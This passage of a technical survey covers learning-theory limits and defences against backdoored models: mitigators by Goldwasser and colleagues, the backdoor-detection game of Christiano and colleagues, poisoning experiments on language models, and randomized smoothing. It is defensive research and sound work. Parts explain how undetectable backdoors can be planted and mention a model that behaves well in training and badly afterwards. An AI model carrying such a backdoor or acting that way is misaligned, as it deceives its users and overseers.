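For some classes of rules, a learner's errors all go in one direction, which gives a partial worst-case guarantee. Servedio describes a learner for conjunctions, which are rules that accept an input only if several conditions all hold. It starts with a list of every possible condition, including contradictory ones, and removes each condition that some positive example violates. Suppose a firewall's true rule is to accept any message with a valid signature, and all accepted messages in the sample also happened to be shorter than a megabyte. The learned rule will then require both conditions and wrongly reject long signed messages. But the learner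 never removes a condition that the true rule contains, so any message the learned rule accepts is also accepted by the true rule. An attacker can cause false rejections but can't get a forbidden message accepted. This holds for every input, provided that the true rule is a conjunction of the listed conditions.

### The hard-core lemma

The minimax argument also applies when no small program is accurate enough. Suppose every Boolean circuit of size s gets a function f wrong on at least 1% of all n-bit inputs. Russell Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma, proved in 1995, shows that there is then a fixed set, containing about 1% of all inputs, on which every sufficiently smaller circuit does barely better than guessing. If there were no such set, then for every set of that size, some smaller circuit would do noticeably better than guessing on it. By the minimax theorem, these circuits could then be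 combined into a vote of size at most s that is wrong on less than 1% of inputs, contradicting the assumption.

An attacker who could draw inputs from the hard-core set would defeat every sufficiently small model about half the time, whereas in the result of Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, the hard inputs depend on the algorithm under attack. However, the hard-core lemma requires f to already be somewhat hard on average, and it doesn't provide an efficient way to find members of the set.

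### Learners for more distributions

Distribution-free learners are rare. A DNF formula is a rule such as "A and B, or C and D and E". Valiant used such formulas as the main example in the original paper on PAC learning, but the fastest known distribution-free learner for them takes time exponential in roughly n^(1/3). Time n^(O(log n)) is enough if the inputs are uniformly random, so that each bit is an independent coin flip, but real data rarely look like that.

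*Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn any learner for uniformly random inputs into one for more complicated distributions. It measures how complicated a distribution is by the number of yes-or-no questions about individual bits needed to split it into uniform pieces. A depth-d decision-tree distribution needs at most d questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. Among the inputs that give the same answers, the remaining bits are uniformly random. The uniform distribution has depth 0, and every distribution over n-bit strings has depth at most n.

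The 2023 method first learns the tree. It then runs the uniform learner separately on the examples in each piece, and it classifies a new input with the hypothesis for the piece the input belongs to. If the uniform learner needs m examples, the running time is about

poly(n) · (dm/ε)^(O(d)),

where poly(n) stands for some fixed power of n. This is polynomial if d is constant and the original learner is efficient.

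To learn the tree, the method needs to request random inputs with particular properties, such as only unsigned files larger than a megabyte. Ordinary PAC learners can't make such requests, and waiting for such files to turn up can take far too long if they are rare. The method can do without these requests only if the distribution is monotone, meaning that changing a bit from 0 to 1 never makes an input less likely.

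Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, prove that nobody can learn the tree efficiently from ordinary random examples. Even checking whether 100-bit strings come from the uniform distribution takes on the order of 2^50 samples. Their new method therefore doesn't try to learn the distribution:

1. Collect a training set and a separate test set from the unknown distribution D*.
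2. For every choice of d bits and every combination of values for them, run the original learner on the training examples with those values, and keep the hypothesis.
3. Find the depth-d tree whose hypotheses together make the fewest errors on the test set.

For n = 100 and d = 3, step 2 takes about 1.3 million runs. There are about 90 trillion possible trees, but the total error at a split is the sum of the errors on its two sides. The algorithm can therefore optimise each side separately, which takes about eight million recursive calls. In general, the running time is n^(O(d)) and the number of examples is 2^(O(d)) times a power of n.

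The tree that step 3 selects may differ from the true one. If it does, the original learner receives examples from a distribution it wasn't designed for, and its hypothesis may fit the training set without being accurate on other inputs. The separate test set protects against this by measuring the error rate of the whole combination on fresh examples.

The 2025 method needs only random examples and a suitable d. The pieces no longer have to be uniform and can come from any family of distributions that the original learner handles, as long as fixing some of the bits leads to another member of the family. If the original learner tolerates noisy labels, so does the new one.

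However, the resulting hypothesis still errs on up to a fraction ε of inputs from D*, and an attacker can target those inputs. Including known attacks in D* helps only if ε is smaller than their share. If 0.1% of the inputs are attacks, a detector with a 0.1% error rate can misclassify every attack. In the bound that Blanc and colleagues prove, reducing ε tenfold can require a hundred times as many test examples, and attacks that nobody has seen yet contribute no examples.

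### Learning most targets

In PAC learning the target may be any function in the class, so the guarantee still holds if an adversary picks it. Blum, Furst and colleagues, in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems*, introduced a weaker kind of learning in 1993, which later work calls heuristic learning. The target f comes from a distribution P over the class, and the learner only has to satisfy

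Pr[the learner predicts f(x) correctly] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability covers the random draw of f from P, the examples, and the test input x from D. A learner with ε = 1% may fail completely on 1% of targets. That is good enough for attacking a cipher, because the users draw their keys at random. It is less useful for a malware detector, since nobody draws the rule that separates malicious from harmless files at random from a known distribution.

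Blum and colleagues wanted to build cryptography from hard learning problems. Worst-case hardness wasn't enough, because a class counts as hard to learn in the worst case even if some algorithm learns all but a few of its targets. Worst-case hardness was also not enough for the cryptosystem of Even, Yacobi and Lempel.

If a class is hard to learn in the heuristic sense, even with an accuracy only slightly above 50%, it yields a pseudorandom generator. This is an efficient program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. Part of the seed selects a target f, and the rest supplies inputs x₁, …, x_m. The generator outputs

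x₁, …, x_m, f(x₁), …, f(x_m).

For example, if selecting the target takes 1,000 random bits and there are 10,000 inputs, the output is 9,000 bits longer than the seed. Any test that could recognise such outputs would reveal a pattern in the labels, and Blum and colleagues use that pattern to build a learner.

They also suggested a simple distribution over targets that resisted every method known at the time. Each target is the parity of one set of log n bits plus the majority of another, modulo 2, where the two sets are disjoint and chosen at random. For n = 1,024, each set has 10 bits, and there are about 10^47 such functions.

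### Five learning paradises

In their October 2026 survey, Goldberg and colleagues ask what it would take to learn every efficiently computable function, meaning every function with a polynomial-size Boolean circuit. They describe five versions of this ability, which they call learning paradises. In all five, the examples or sequences must come from a source that an efficient program can simulate.

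| Paradise | What the learner receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The beginning of a sequence from an unknown source | Generate the next block with nearly the right probabilities |
| Distribution learning | Samples from an unknown distribution | Output a program that generates nearly the same distribution |
| Agnostic learning | Examples whose labels may be noisy or follow no fixed rule | Predict almost as well as the best circuit of a given size |
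| PAC learning | Random examples and answers to its own queries, for any target | Output a hypothesis with a small error rate |
| Heuristic learning | Random examples for a randomly drawn target | Predict slightly better than guessing |

Each paradise implies the one below it. For example, someone who can extrapolate can also learn a distribution by treating independent samples from it as a sequence. The step from PAC learning to heuristic learning is harder because the PAC learner may query the target at inputs of its choice, which the heuristic learner may not do. The proof uses the PAC learner to break all pseudorandom generators, including the one that Blum and colleagues build from the target distribution. Breaking that generator then yields a learner that needs only random examples.

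All five paradises would exist if every NP problem were easy on average, as in Impagliazzo's Heuristica. The proof starts from an algorithm like Hirahara's compression test in the previous section, which distinguishes strings with a short, fast program from strings without one. The algorithm is right on every string of either kind, so it can be used to learn every target instead of most.

Goldberg and colleagues explain how such an algorithm leads to a learner. Suppose f has a description of 1,000 bits, and a learner has 10,000 examples with uniformly random inputs. The inputs and their labels together have a program about 9,000 bits shorter than they would need if the labels were random, so the algorithm can distinguish the true labels from random ones. If we replace the true labels with random bits one at a time, the algorithm's output must change at some point. At that point the output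 depends on whether the next label is correct, and the learner can use this to guess the label of a new input.

With ℓ labels, a test that distinguishes the two cases with advantage a yields a predictor that is right with probability at least 1/2 + a/(2ℓ). For a = 90% and ℓ = 10,000, this lower bound is only 50.0045%. Boosting can amplify this advantage, but the formula ln m/(2γ²), where m is the number of points and γ = a/(2ℓ), gives about 3.4 billion rounds for a million points. The method is efficient in theory because the number of rounds grows only polynomially, but it isn't practical.

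Even in these worlds, the guarantee would hold only on average over test inputs. The learners would work for every target, but the secret point in the earlier example would be as hard to find as before.

### Why cryptography rules out all five

A pseudorandom function is an efficient function with a secret key. It looks like a random function to anyone who can query it but doesn't know the key. Such functions exist if one-way functions exist.

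A heuristic learner for all small circuits could break any pseudorandom function. An attacker is given a black box that contains either this function with a random key or a truly random function. The attacker queries the box at random inputs, trains the learner on the answers, and compares its prediction at a new input with the box's output. The prediction is right noticeably more than half the time if the function is pseudorandom, whereas no learner can do better than half on inputs it hasn't seen if the function is truly random. If the learner is right 51% of the time on the pseudorandom function, 40,000 repetitions are usually enough to notice the difference.

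The other paradises all imply heuristic learning, so secure cryptography rules out all five. This is consistent with the success of machine learning, because developers train models on particular tasks, and nobody has shown that their methods can learn arbitrary circuits.

Restricting the class does not always help. A single halfspace is easy to learn, but intersections of halfspaces, which require several linear conditions to hold at once, are probably hard. An efficient PAC learner for intersections of n^c halfspaces, for some constant c > 0, could be used to solve a version of the shortest vector problem in every lattice. The proof uses Regev's encryption schemes. Anyone can encrypt random bits with the public key, which produces labelled examples of the decryption function. A learner that predicts the label of a new example has decrypted a message, and breaking these schemes is at least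 as hard as solving the lattice problem in the worst case.

Complexity theorists have built learners for some restricted classes of circuits from proofs that small circuits in those classes can't compute certain functions. Many such proofs contain an efficient test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random ones. In 2016 Carmosino and colleagues turned such tests into learners, but these require uniformly random inputs and the ability to query the target function. Karchmer (2023), in *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs*, points out that if such tests could be turned into PAC learners for every class of circuits, standard assumptions of lattice-based cryptography would be false.

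### Does P ≠ NP make learning hard?

All of these arguments assume that secure cryptography exists, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (2008), Applebaum, Barak and Xiao asked whether P ≠ NP alone implies that no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn all small circuits. They concluded that the usual kinds of reduction are unlikely to prove that it does.

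Such a reduction would use a learner to decide whether a formula can be true. It would construct a program C from the formula, and C would turn random coin flips r into a labelled example with input C₁(r) and label C₂(r). The learner would return a hypothesis, which the reduction would use to make its decision.

Applebaum and colleagues noticed that one can replace the learner with a program that inverts C₁. To predict the label of an input x, find coin flips r with C₁(r) = x and compute C₂(r). If x determines the label, any such r gives the right answer. So the reduction would also show how to decide formulas by inverting efficient functions, and this would have consequences that are either implausible or far beyond what anyone can prove:

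- If the reduction fixes all its calls to the learner in advance and uses the hypotheses only as black boxes, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level.
- If it calls the learner in a constant number of rounds, any NP problem that is hard on average yields a one-way function. Proving this would be a major breakthrough in cryptography.

Reductions with an unlimited number of rounds remain possible.

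Blanc, Koch and colleagues avoided this barrier in 2025 by limiting the number of examples. They constructed a class with one target for each logical formula φ. The target uses an error-correcting code to encode the first assignment of variables that makes φ true. It returns the i-th bit of the encoded assignment on the input (φ, i) and 0 on all other inputs. If no assignment makes φ true, the target is 0 everywhere.

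A single example with label 1 reveals φ, from which a learner with unlimited time can work out the assignment. If the number of examples is proportional to n, a learner can read most of the encoded assignment directly from the examples. With fewer examples, a learner has to fill in the missing bits, which amounts to finding the assignment.

The proof shows how to solve φ with a fast learner that needs only, say, 10 examples:

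1. Choose 10 random positions i and guess the labels of the inputs (φ, i) by flipping coins.
2. Run the learner on these examples and use its hypothesis to predict every bit of the encoded assignment.
3. Decode the result and check whether it makes φ true. If it doesn't, start again.

All 10 guesses are right with probability 1/1,024, so a satisfiable formula needs on the order of a thousand attempts. The hypothesis only has to be right on most positions, because decoding the error-correcting code removes the remaining errors. As with the permanent, the target's known algebraic structure makes it possible to turn an average-case guarantee into an exact answer.

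With 1,000 examples the procedure would take about 2^1000 attempts, so it is useless for learners that need that many. This limit is also why the 2008 barrier doesn't apply, since the barrier concerns reductions that work with every efficient learner, however many examples the learner needs. The guessed labels usually fit no target in the class, and the reduction works only because a small batch of guesses is sometimes right.

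Unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, no efficient algorithm can learn this class from a number of examples proportional to log n, even if it may output an efficient hypothesis of any form. But most developers have far more data than that, and with more data the class becomes easy to learn.

In *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) limit the form of the hypothesis instead of the number of examples. Their targets are monotone formulas of size n, which contain "and" and "or" but no "not". The learner must output a monotone circuit, which may be larger than any fixed power of n. If 3SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, learning these formulas takes time n^(Ω(log n)), which is more than polynomial. A learner allowed to output circuits with "not" gates might still be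 faster, and Cavalar and colleagues think proving otherwise is beyond reach for now.

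## Can a reduction remove a hidden backdoor from a trained model?

A reduction can remove a backdoor if the correct labels follow a pattern that links the label of one input to the labels of others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) by applying the self-correction of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld to trained models. The user doesn't have to find out whether the model has a backdoor, which matters because some backdoors can't be detected even by reading the weights. One of the researchers who devised those backdoors, Or Zamir, compares the method to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

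### An untrusted model and honest data

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns. As with the bank's loan model, the seller may have planted a backdoor, such as a secret list of people whose returns always pass.

In this threat model, the attacker supplies the model and picks the input x* that the user wants to classify. The attacker can't influence D, the natural distribution of correctly labelled examples. Many functions have an error rate of at most ε₀ on D, and a backdoor is a malicious choice among them. This definition covers every backdoor that leaves average accuracy intact, however the attacker planted it.

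The user relies on the model being accurate, which they can check with a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/ε₀². They also rely on D belonging to a family of distributions for which a mitigator exists, and this they have to take on trust. A mitigator is a procedure that wraps or replaces a suspect model to remove the effect of any backdoor without first detecting it.

### The same answer from every accurate model

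A mitigator is secure, by Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, if its output is nearly the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplies. For each D there has to be a distribution of clean models that depends on D but not on the supplied model f. Let M(f) be the model that the mitigator produces from f, and let g be a random clean model. Then for every f with an error rate of at most ε₀ and every set A of models,

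|Pr[M(f) ∈ A] − Pr[g ∈ A]| ≤ negl(s),

where the user sets the security parameter s. M(f) must also have an error rate of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability. Goldwasser and colleagues call this canonicalization. An honest model is one of the possible choices of f, so an attacker gains practically nothing by supplying a backdoored one instead.

The guarantee holds for every accurate model and every input x*, but it doesn't ensure that the answer at x* is correct. The clean model may still be wrong on a fraction ε₁ of inputs. An attacker can no longer choose which inputs these are, but one who knows such an input can still submit it.

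Mitigation can make a good model worse. Suppose the correct labels follow a simple rule except for one rare family of malicious files, and an honest supplier has trained the model to recognise that family. A mitigator that outputs the simple rule will mislabel those files. In the parity example, the vote likewise replaced a correct answer at an exceptional input with a wrong one.

A global mitigator outputs an entire clean model, while a local mitigator takes an input x* and returns only the answer for that input. Both must use fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the user could ignore the supplied model and train a new one.

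### Labels that combine a few parities

The global mitigator of Goldwasser and colleagues works on inputs of n bits, with each bit written as 1 or −1. For a set S of positions, let χ_S(x) be the product of the bits of x in S, which is parity in this notation. Every function f is a weighted sum of these parities, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

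(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero coefficient is at least τ in absolute value, so this one is ½-heavy. For any function with values 1 and −1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so if the function is τ-heavy, it has at most 1/τ² nonzero coefficients.

Suppose that D has uniformly random inputs and that its labels are close to some τ-heavy function h. The mitigator then does the following:

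1. Query the supplied model f to list the sets S that have a large coefficient in f.
2. For each set on the list, average χ_S(x)·y over fresh labelled examples (x, y). This estimates the coefficient in nature's labels.
3. Output the sum of the listed parities with these new weights or, for yes-or-no labels, the sign of that sum.

Step 1 uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a search method from cryptography that avoids trying all 2^n sets. It splits the sets into those that contain position 1 and those that don't. It estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group by querying f at random pairs of inputs that agree in all later positions. It drops groups whose sum is too small, splits the rest according to position 2, and so on. Few groups remain after each round because all the squared coefficients add up to at most 1.

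The attacker can influence only the list of sets, because the weights come from nature's data, which the attacker doesn't control. Even the influence on the list is negligible. If f and h both have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², each coefficient of f is within τ/3 of the corresponding coefficient of h. Every set that h uses therefore has a coefficient of at least 2τ/3 in f, and every other set has one of at most τ/3. A cutoff at τ/2 separates the two groups, so every model this accurate leads to the same list.

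For yes-or-no labels, the error rates of f and h may be at most (τ/12)², which is about 0.17% for the majority of three bits. This method can't work with an error much larger than τ². If h has a coefficient of size τ, an attacker can supply a model f that lacks that parity, which adds only τ² to the mean squared error, and the search through f would never find it.

The accuracy requirement becomes severe for more complicated rules. Decision trees that check at most log₂ n bits of each input are 2/n-heavy. For n = 128, the limit is seven bits, τ is 1/64, and the supplied model may be wrong on at most one input in 590,000. A user would need to run about 1.8 million tests without an error to confirm this.

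In return, the mitigator runs in polynomial time. The known method for learning such functions from random examples takes time on the order of n^(log n), which is about 6 × 10^14 for n = 128. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. The supplied model helps because the user can choose which inputs to query, which random examples don't allow.

### Labels that are nearly linear

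Goldwasser and colleagues built a local mitigator for models that predict a number, such as a risk score, from n numerical features. They assumed that the inputs are uniformly random in a convex set (one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points) and that the correct value is close to h(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_nx_n + b on most inputs.

The method for linear functions in the section on self-correction would query the model at a random u and at x* − u, but x* − u can lie outside the convex set, where nobody has tested the model. For example, in a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, a random u almost always lies near the surface and nearly at right angles to x*. If x* is also near the surface, x* − u has a length of about 1.4. Even when x* − u stays inside the set, its distribution depends on x*, so the attacker can place errors where the queries are likely to land.

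Correlated sampling solves both problems by drawing two points that lie on a line with x*, each of them uniformly random by itself:

1. Draw x uniformly from the set.
2. Follow the line from x* through x to the edge of the set, and let t be its length.
3. Draw a number v uniformly between 0 and 1, and let x′ be the point on this line at distance t·v^(1/n) from x*.
4. Query the model at x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*.

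The exponent 1/n in step 3 accounts for how volume grows with distance. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 2^(−100) of the volume lies within half a radius of the centre. If x* is the centre, choosing x′ uniformly along the line would put it in that region half the time. The exponent 1/n instead gives x′ the same distribution as x. If the model is inaccurate on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it is inaccurate at x or x′ is therefore at most 2ε, whatever x* the attacker picks.

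If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x*, the estimate in step 4 is

(r′·f(x) − r·f(x′))/(r′ − r).

This equals h(x*) if f agrees with h at both points, but small errors in f grow by a factor of about n. For n = 100, half of all draws lie between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way to the edge, so x and x′ are typically only about 1% of the line apart. Extending the line back over the other 99% magnifies any error about a hundredfold.

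The mitigator discards pairs that are too close together and takes the median of the remaining estimates. Guaranteeing an answer within δ of h(x*) requires the supplied model to be within δ/(20n) of the correct score on at least 99% of inputs. For n = 100 and δ = 1, the model must be within 1/2000 of the correct score on those inputs. If the mitigator draws 320·s pairs, it fails with probability at most 4e^(−s). For s = 20, it draws 6,400 pairs and fails with probability below one in a hundred million.

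The mitigator uses no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on n, while learning a linear function takes on the order of n labelled examples. However, the user must still check that the model is accurate on 99% of inputs, which takes about 300 labelled examples with no failures. With 100 features, the user could fit their own linear function to those 300 examples, so the mitigator reduces the number of labels needed only when there are far more features. But with a million features, predicting to within 1 of the correct value requires a model accurate to one part in 20 million.

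The attacker still fully controls the answer within the margin of δ. This matters if a bank rejects every score below a threshold and an applicant's true score is close to it. The user can weaken this control by adding a random offset to the answer and rounding down to a multiple of βδ, for a chosen β. The attacker's choice of model then changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 1/β. With β = 10, the change is at most about 10 percentage points, but the error can reach 11δ.

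Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version that removes the attacker's bias. It estimates how far the attacker has shifted the predictions by comparing the model with fresh labelled examples, whose noise must be symmetric around zero, and then subtracts the shift. The answer is then correct on average at every x*, and for large n an error of δ/n grows only to δ/n^(1/10). However, the result is purely asymptotic. The proof bounds the failure probability with s examples by 4·exp(−(ln s)²/1152), which drops below 1 only when s exceeds about 2 × 10^17.

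### Polynomial labels

If the correct scores follow a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator draws d + 1 points on a line through x*, each uniformly random on its own, and interpolates from the scores there to the score at x*, as in the self-correction of the permanent. But real-valued answers may be slightly off, unlike answers in a finite field, which are either right or wrong.

These slight errors can grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d. For n = 100 and d = 2, this is about four billion, so a prediction within 1 needs a model accurate to within a quarter of a billionth on at least 97.5% of inputs. For d = 3, the factor is about 1.5 × 10^15, which nearly exhausts the precision of ordinary floating-point numbers. Each trial takes only d + 1 queries. Learning the polynomial from scratch would take at least as many examples as it has coefficients, or 5,151 for n = 100 and d = 2.

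Better algorithms can't avoid a loss of this general kind. On the 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the polynomial 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre, equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.1 on 99.5% of the ball, because almost all of the volume lies near the surface. A model that returns 0 everywhere is therefore accurate to 0.1 on 99.5% of inputs whether the true function is 0 or 1 − |x|². The two functions differ by 1 at the centre, but no number of queries to the model can show which is the true one. Goldwasser and colleagues use powers of this polynomial to prove that the loss must be at least n^(cd), for some constant c > 0, if the mitigator has to approximate the true function using only the model.

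### Labels that no mitigator can handle

No mitigator can work for all distributions and also require far fewer resources than training a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. If such a mitigator existed, a learner without any model could collect a large random sample and treat it as the whole distribution. The learner would have every label in the sample, so it could answer the mitigator's queries itself. The resulting hypothesis would be accurate on the sample and, if the sample is large enough, on the original distribution. The learner would therefore do nearly as well as the mitigator, even though it was not given a model.

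This argument doesn't rule out the mitigators for parities, linear functions and polynomials, because these mitigators need uniformly random inputs, and a finite sample is far from uniform over all inputs.

A uniform distribution isn't enough either if the labels have no structure. If the label of each n-bit string is chosen by a separate coin flip, the labels at other inputs contain no information about the label at x*. Even if the supplied model is honest, a mitigator can only store the labels it has seen and guess the rest. According to Goldwasser and colleagues' lower bound, a learner with about 2(k + q) labelled examples and no model can match a mitigator that uses k labelled examples and q queries, as long as k and q are each at most a quarter of the number of inputs.

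### Would real security data qualify?

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence and leave open whether real-world data commonly follow any pattern that makes mitigation possible. Most security tasks are a poor fit for the patterns they can handle.

One obstacle is that real inputs aren't uniformly distributed. Almost no random string of bits is a working program, so a malware detector's accuracy on real files is no evidence of how it would answer the mitigator's queries. Tax returns are far from uniform too, since income, deductions and tax owed depend on one another. In principle, correlated sampling extends to any distribution with a known density. One would draw x′ along the line from x* through x, in proportion to the density there times r^(n−1), where r is the distance from x* and r^(n−1) accounts for how volume grows with distance. But nobody knows the density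 of tax returns. And if the line contains no plausible return other than x, x′ will practically coincide with x, and the model's answers at the two points won't determine a line.

The theory also requires labels that are close to a short sum of parities or a low-degree polynomial. A credit score that adds points for income and repayment history is linear by design, so it meets this condition, but a bank that knows this can usually fit the score on its own. Whether a file is malicious depends on what the program does when it runs, and changing a few bits can turn a harmless program into a harmful one. Nobody has shown that such labels meet the condition.

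Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers at points near x*, needs no algebraic pattern. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop a dishonest supplier, who can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near x* without noticeably reducing its accuracy.

### If the trigger is random

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which the attacker has more control over the function but doesn't pick the input. The trigger is the input at which the backdoor takes effect. For a class F of yes-or-no functions, the game runs as follows:

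1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and a function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that gives the wrong answer at x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of D.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
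|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the correct labels | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input | The attacker | Chance |
| What the defender can use | Queries to the model and, in some versions, correctly labelled examples | The full description of the function and examples that it has labelled |
| What the defender has to do | Give an answer that hardly depends on which accurate model the attacker supplied | Decide whether the input is a trigger |

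The random trigger is essential. For example, in a class where each function returns 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere, an attacker who could choose f after seeing x* could pick the f that returns 1 at x* and a backdoored function that returns 1 at some other random point. The defender would then receive a function and an unrelated random input whether or not the function was backdoored, and could do no better than guess.

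With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of points on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. For halfspaces on 100-bit inputs it is 101. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)),

where Θ hides constant factors.

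To win, the defender draws a batch of about 1/(5ε) examples labelled by the function they received, learns a hypothesis from them, and uses it to predict the label of the suspicious input. They repeat this with fresh batches and reject the input if most predictions disagree with the function's output. Each batch is small enough that, with probability at least 80%, it contains no point where f and f* differ. In that case, all the examples are consistent with f, so the hypothesis is likely to predict f(x*) correctly for a random x*. For halfspaces on 100 bits and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, each batch has about 200,000 examples, and with enough repetitions the defender loses about 0.15% of the time.

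If ε is at least 1/VC(F), the attacker can choose D to be uniform over a set of points that functions in F can label in every possible way, and flip the answer only at x*. The backdoored function then looks as normal as the original.

Efficient defenders can use the same strategy whenever the class has an efficient PAC learner, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The reverse is false, at least if all programs have access to a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues also found a natural class, small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, for which defence is much faster than any learning algorithm. The defender only checks how many tests the tree applies to the input before reaching an output.

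Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 endpoints and the backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion. Every input that follows the same path as x* in both f and f* gets different answers from the two trees, so the two paths contain at least 40 questions in total. In the original tree, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs lead to 20 or more questions. If x* isn't one of those inputs, its path in f* has at least 21 questions. A defender who rejects every input that leads to 20 or more questions will therefore be right more than 99.9% of the time.

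For general Boolean circuits, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof uses an obfuscator, a program that rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it started from. The original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The backdoored one contains a modified key that works on every input except x*, and a stored wrong answer for x*. To anyone with only the modified key, the right answer at x* looks like a random bit, so a defender can't tell that the stored one is wrong. Choudhary and colleagues note that such obfuscation could also plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and language models, but that it remains impractical.

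These theorems assume a random trigger, which limits what they mean for security. They cover a seller who wants to favour a taxpayer who resembles a random draw from the population, but not a seller who looks for an unusual return on which a backdoor would be easy to hide. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their motivating application, a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, because the inputs on which it misbehaves need not be random.

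### Backdoors planted through labels alone

Many attackers can't edit a model's weights but can add mislabelled examples to its training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't hide the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor.

Suppose an attacker labels inputs as triggers or non-triggers according to a secret rule V, and ordinary training on these labels produces a model that reacts to new triggers. The model has then learned V from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training procedure and get a predictor for V with the same bound on its error rate. If V is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

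Kaneko tested two kinds of secret key in experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When finding the key amounted to solving a close relative of the learning with errors problem, both stayed at chance level.

The theorem does not cover backdoors based on digital signatures, because the attacker writes the signature check directly into the model. Even for poisoned labels, the defender needs examples of triggers, which may not be available until someone has used the backdoor. The theorem is also only about reconstructing V. A defender with a good predictor for V can block most triggers, but an attacker may still find triggers it misses, since its error rate is only an average.

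### When mitigation works and detection fails

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares the two kinds of defence for an honestly trained model. The trainer sends the model f to an attacker, who replies with a batch of inputs. A defence by detection must flag the batch if f makes too many errors on it. A defence by mitigation may instead return better answers than f would. Both may flag ordinary inputs only with small probability.

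A classification task, where each input has one correct answer, can be defended by detection exactly when it can be defended by mitigation. A detector can serve as a mitigator if it returns f's answers along with its flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares its answers with f's and flags the batch when too many differ.

A user with a backdoored model can also compare the model's answers with the mitigator's. If the backdoor is undetectable, the user cannot find a triggering input without the secret key. But once the attacker submits one, the two answers may differ, and the user can then treat the input as suspicious, although ordinary errors also cause differences.

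The comparison fails for generative tasks because a prompt can have more than one good answer. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task that can be defended by mitigation but not by detection. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to an input of level k is also an input, of level at least k + √k (rounded down). Each input carries a cryptographic proof that whoever made it had enough digital signatures for its level, and the training examples supply these signatures. Half of ordinary inputs are encrypted in a way that still lets a model compute with them.

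An attacker can start with an easy input and keep feeding the model's answers back to it until the model fails. The attacker then produces an encrypted version of the input that caused the failure. No efficient detector can distinguish this version from ordinary encrypted inputs, even with far more examples than the trainer used.

A mitigator needs only slightly more data than the trainer. If the trainer used about 10,000 examples, the model's own answers reach a level of about 10,100. The mitigator can draw roughly 100 fresh examples that the attacker has never seen and use them to answer inputs of that level. This works as long as the attacker has far fewer examples than the trainer. The proof also assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, and the task is artificial, so it remains open whether the result holds for natural generative tasks such as answering questions.

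## Do added noise, robust training or abstention give guarantees against chosen inputs?

The mitigators of the previous section require labels that follow an algebraic pattern, and most security tasks don't seem to have one. Added noise, robust training and abstention work without such a pattern. Each starts from something that is accurate on average and adds a partial worst-case guarantee.

| Method | What it needs | Worst-case guarantee | What remains average-case |
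|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | A classifier that is usually right on noisy copies of an input | No small change to the input alters the answer | Whether the answer is right |
| Robust learning | A PAC learner and a set of changes an attacker may make | The answer stays right after any change in the set | The input that the attacker starts from |
| Learning with abstention | Labelled examples and a class that contains the true rule | Few wrong answers in a batch, whoever picked the inputs | How often the learner refuses ordinary inputs |

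### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every image within distance R of x, where

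R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

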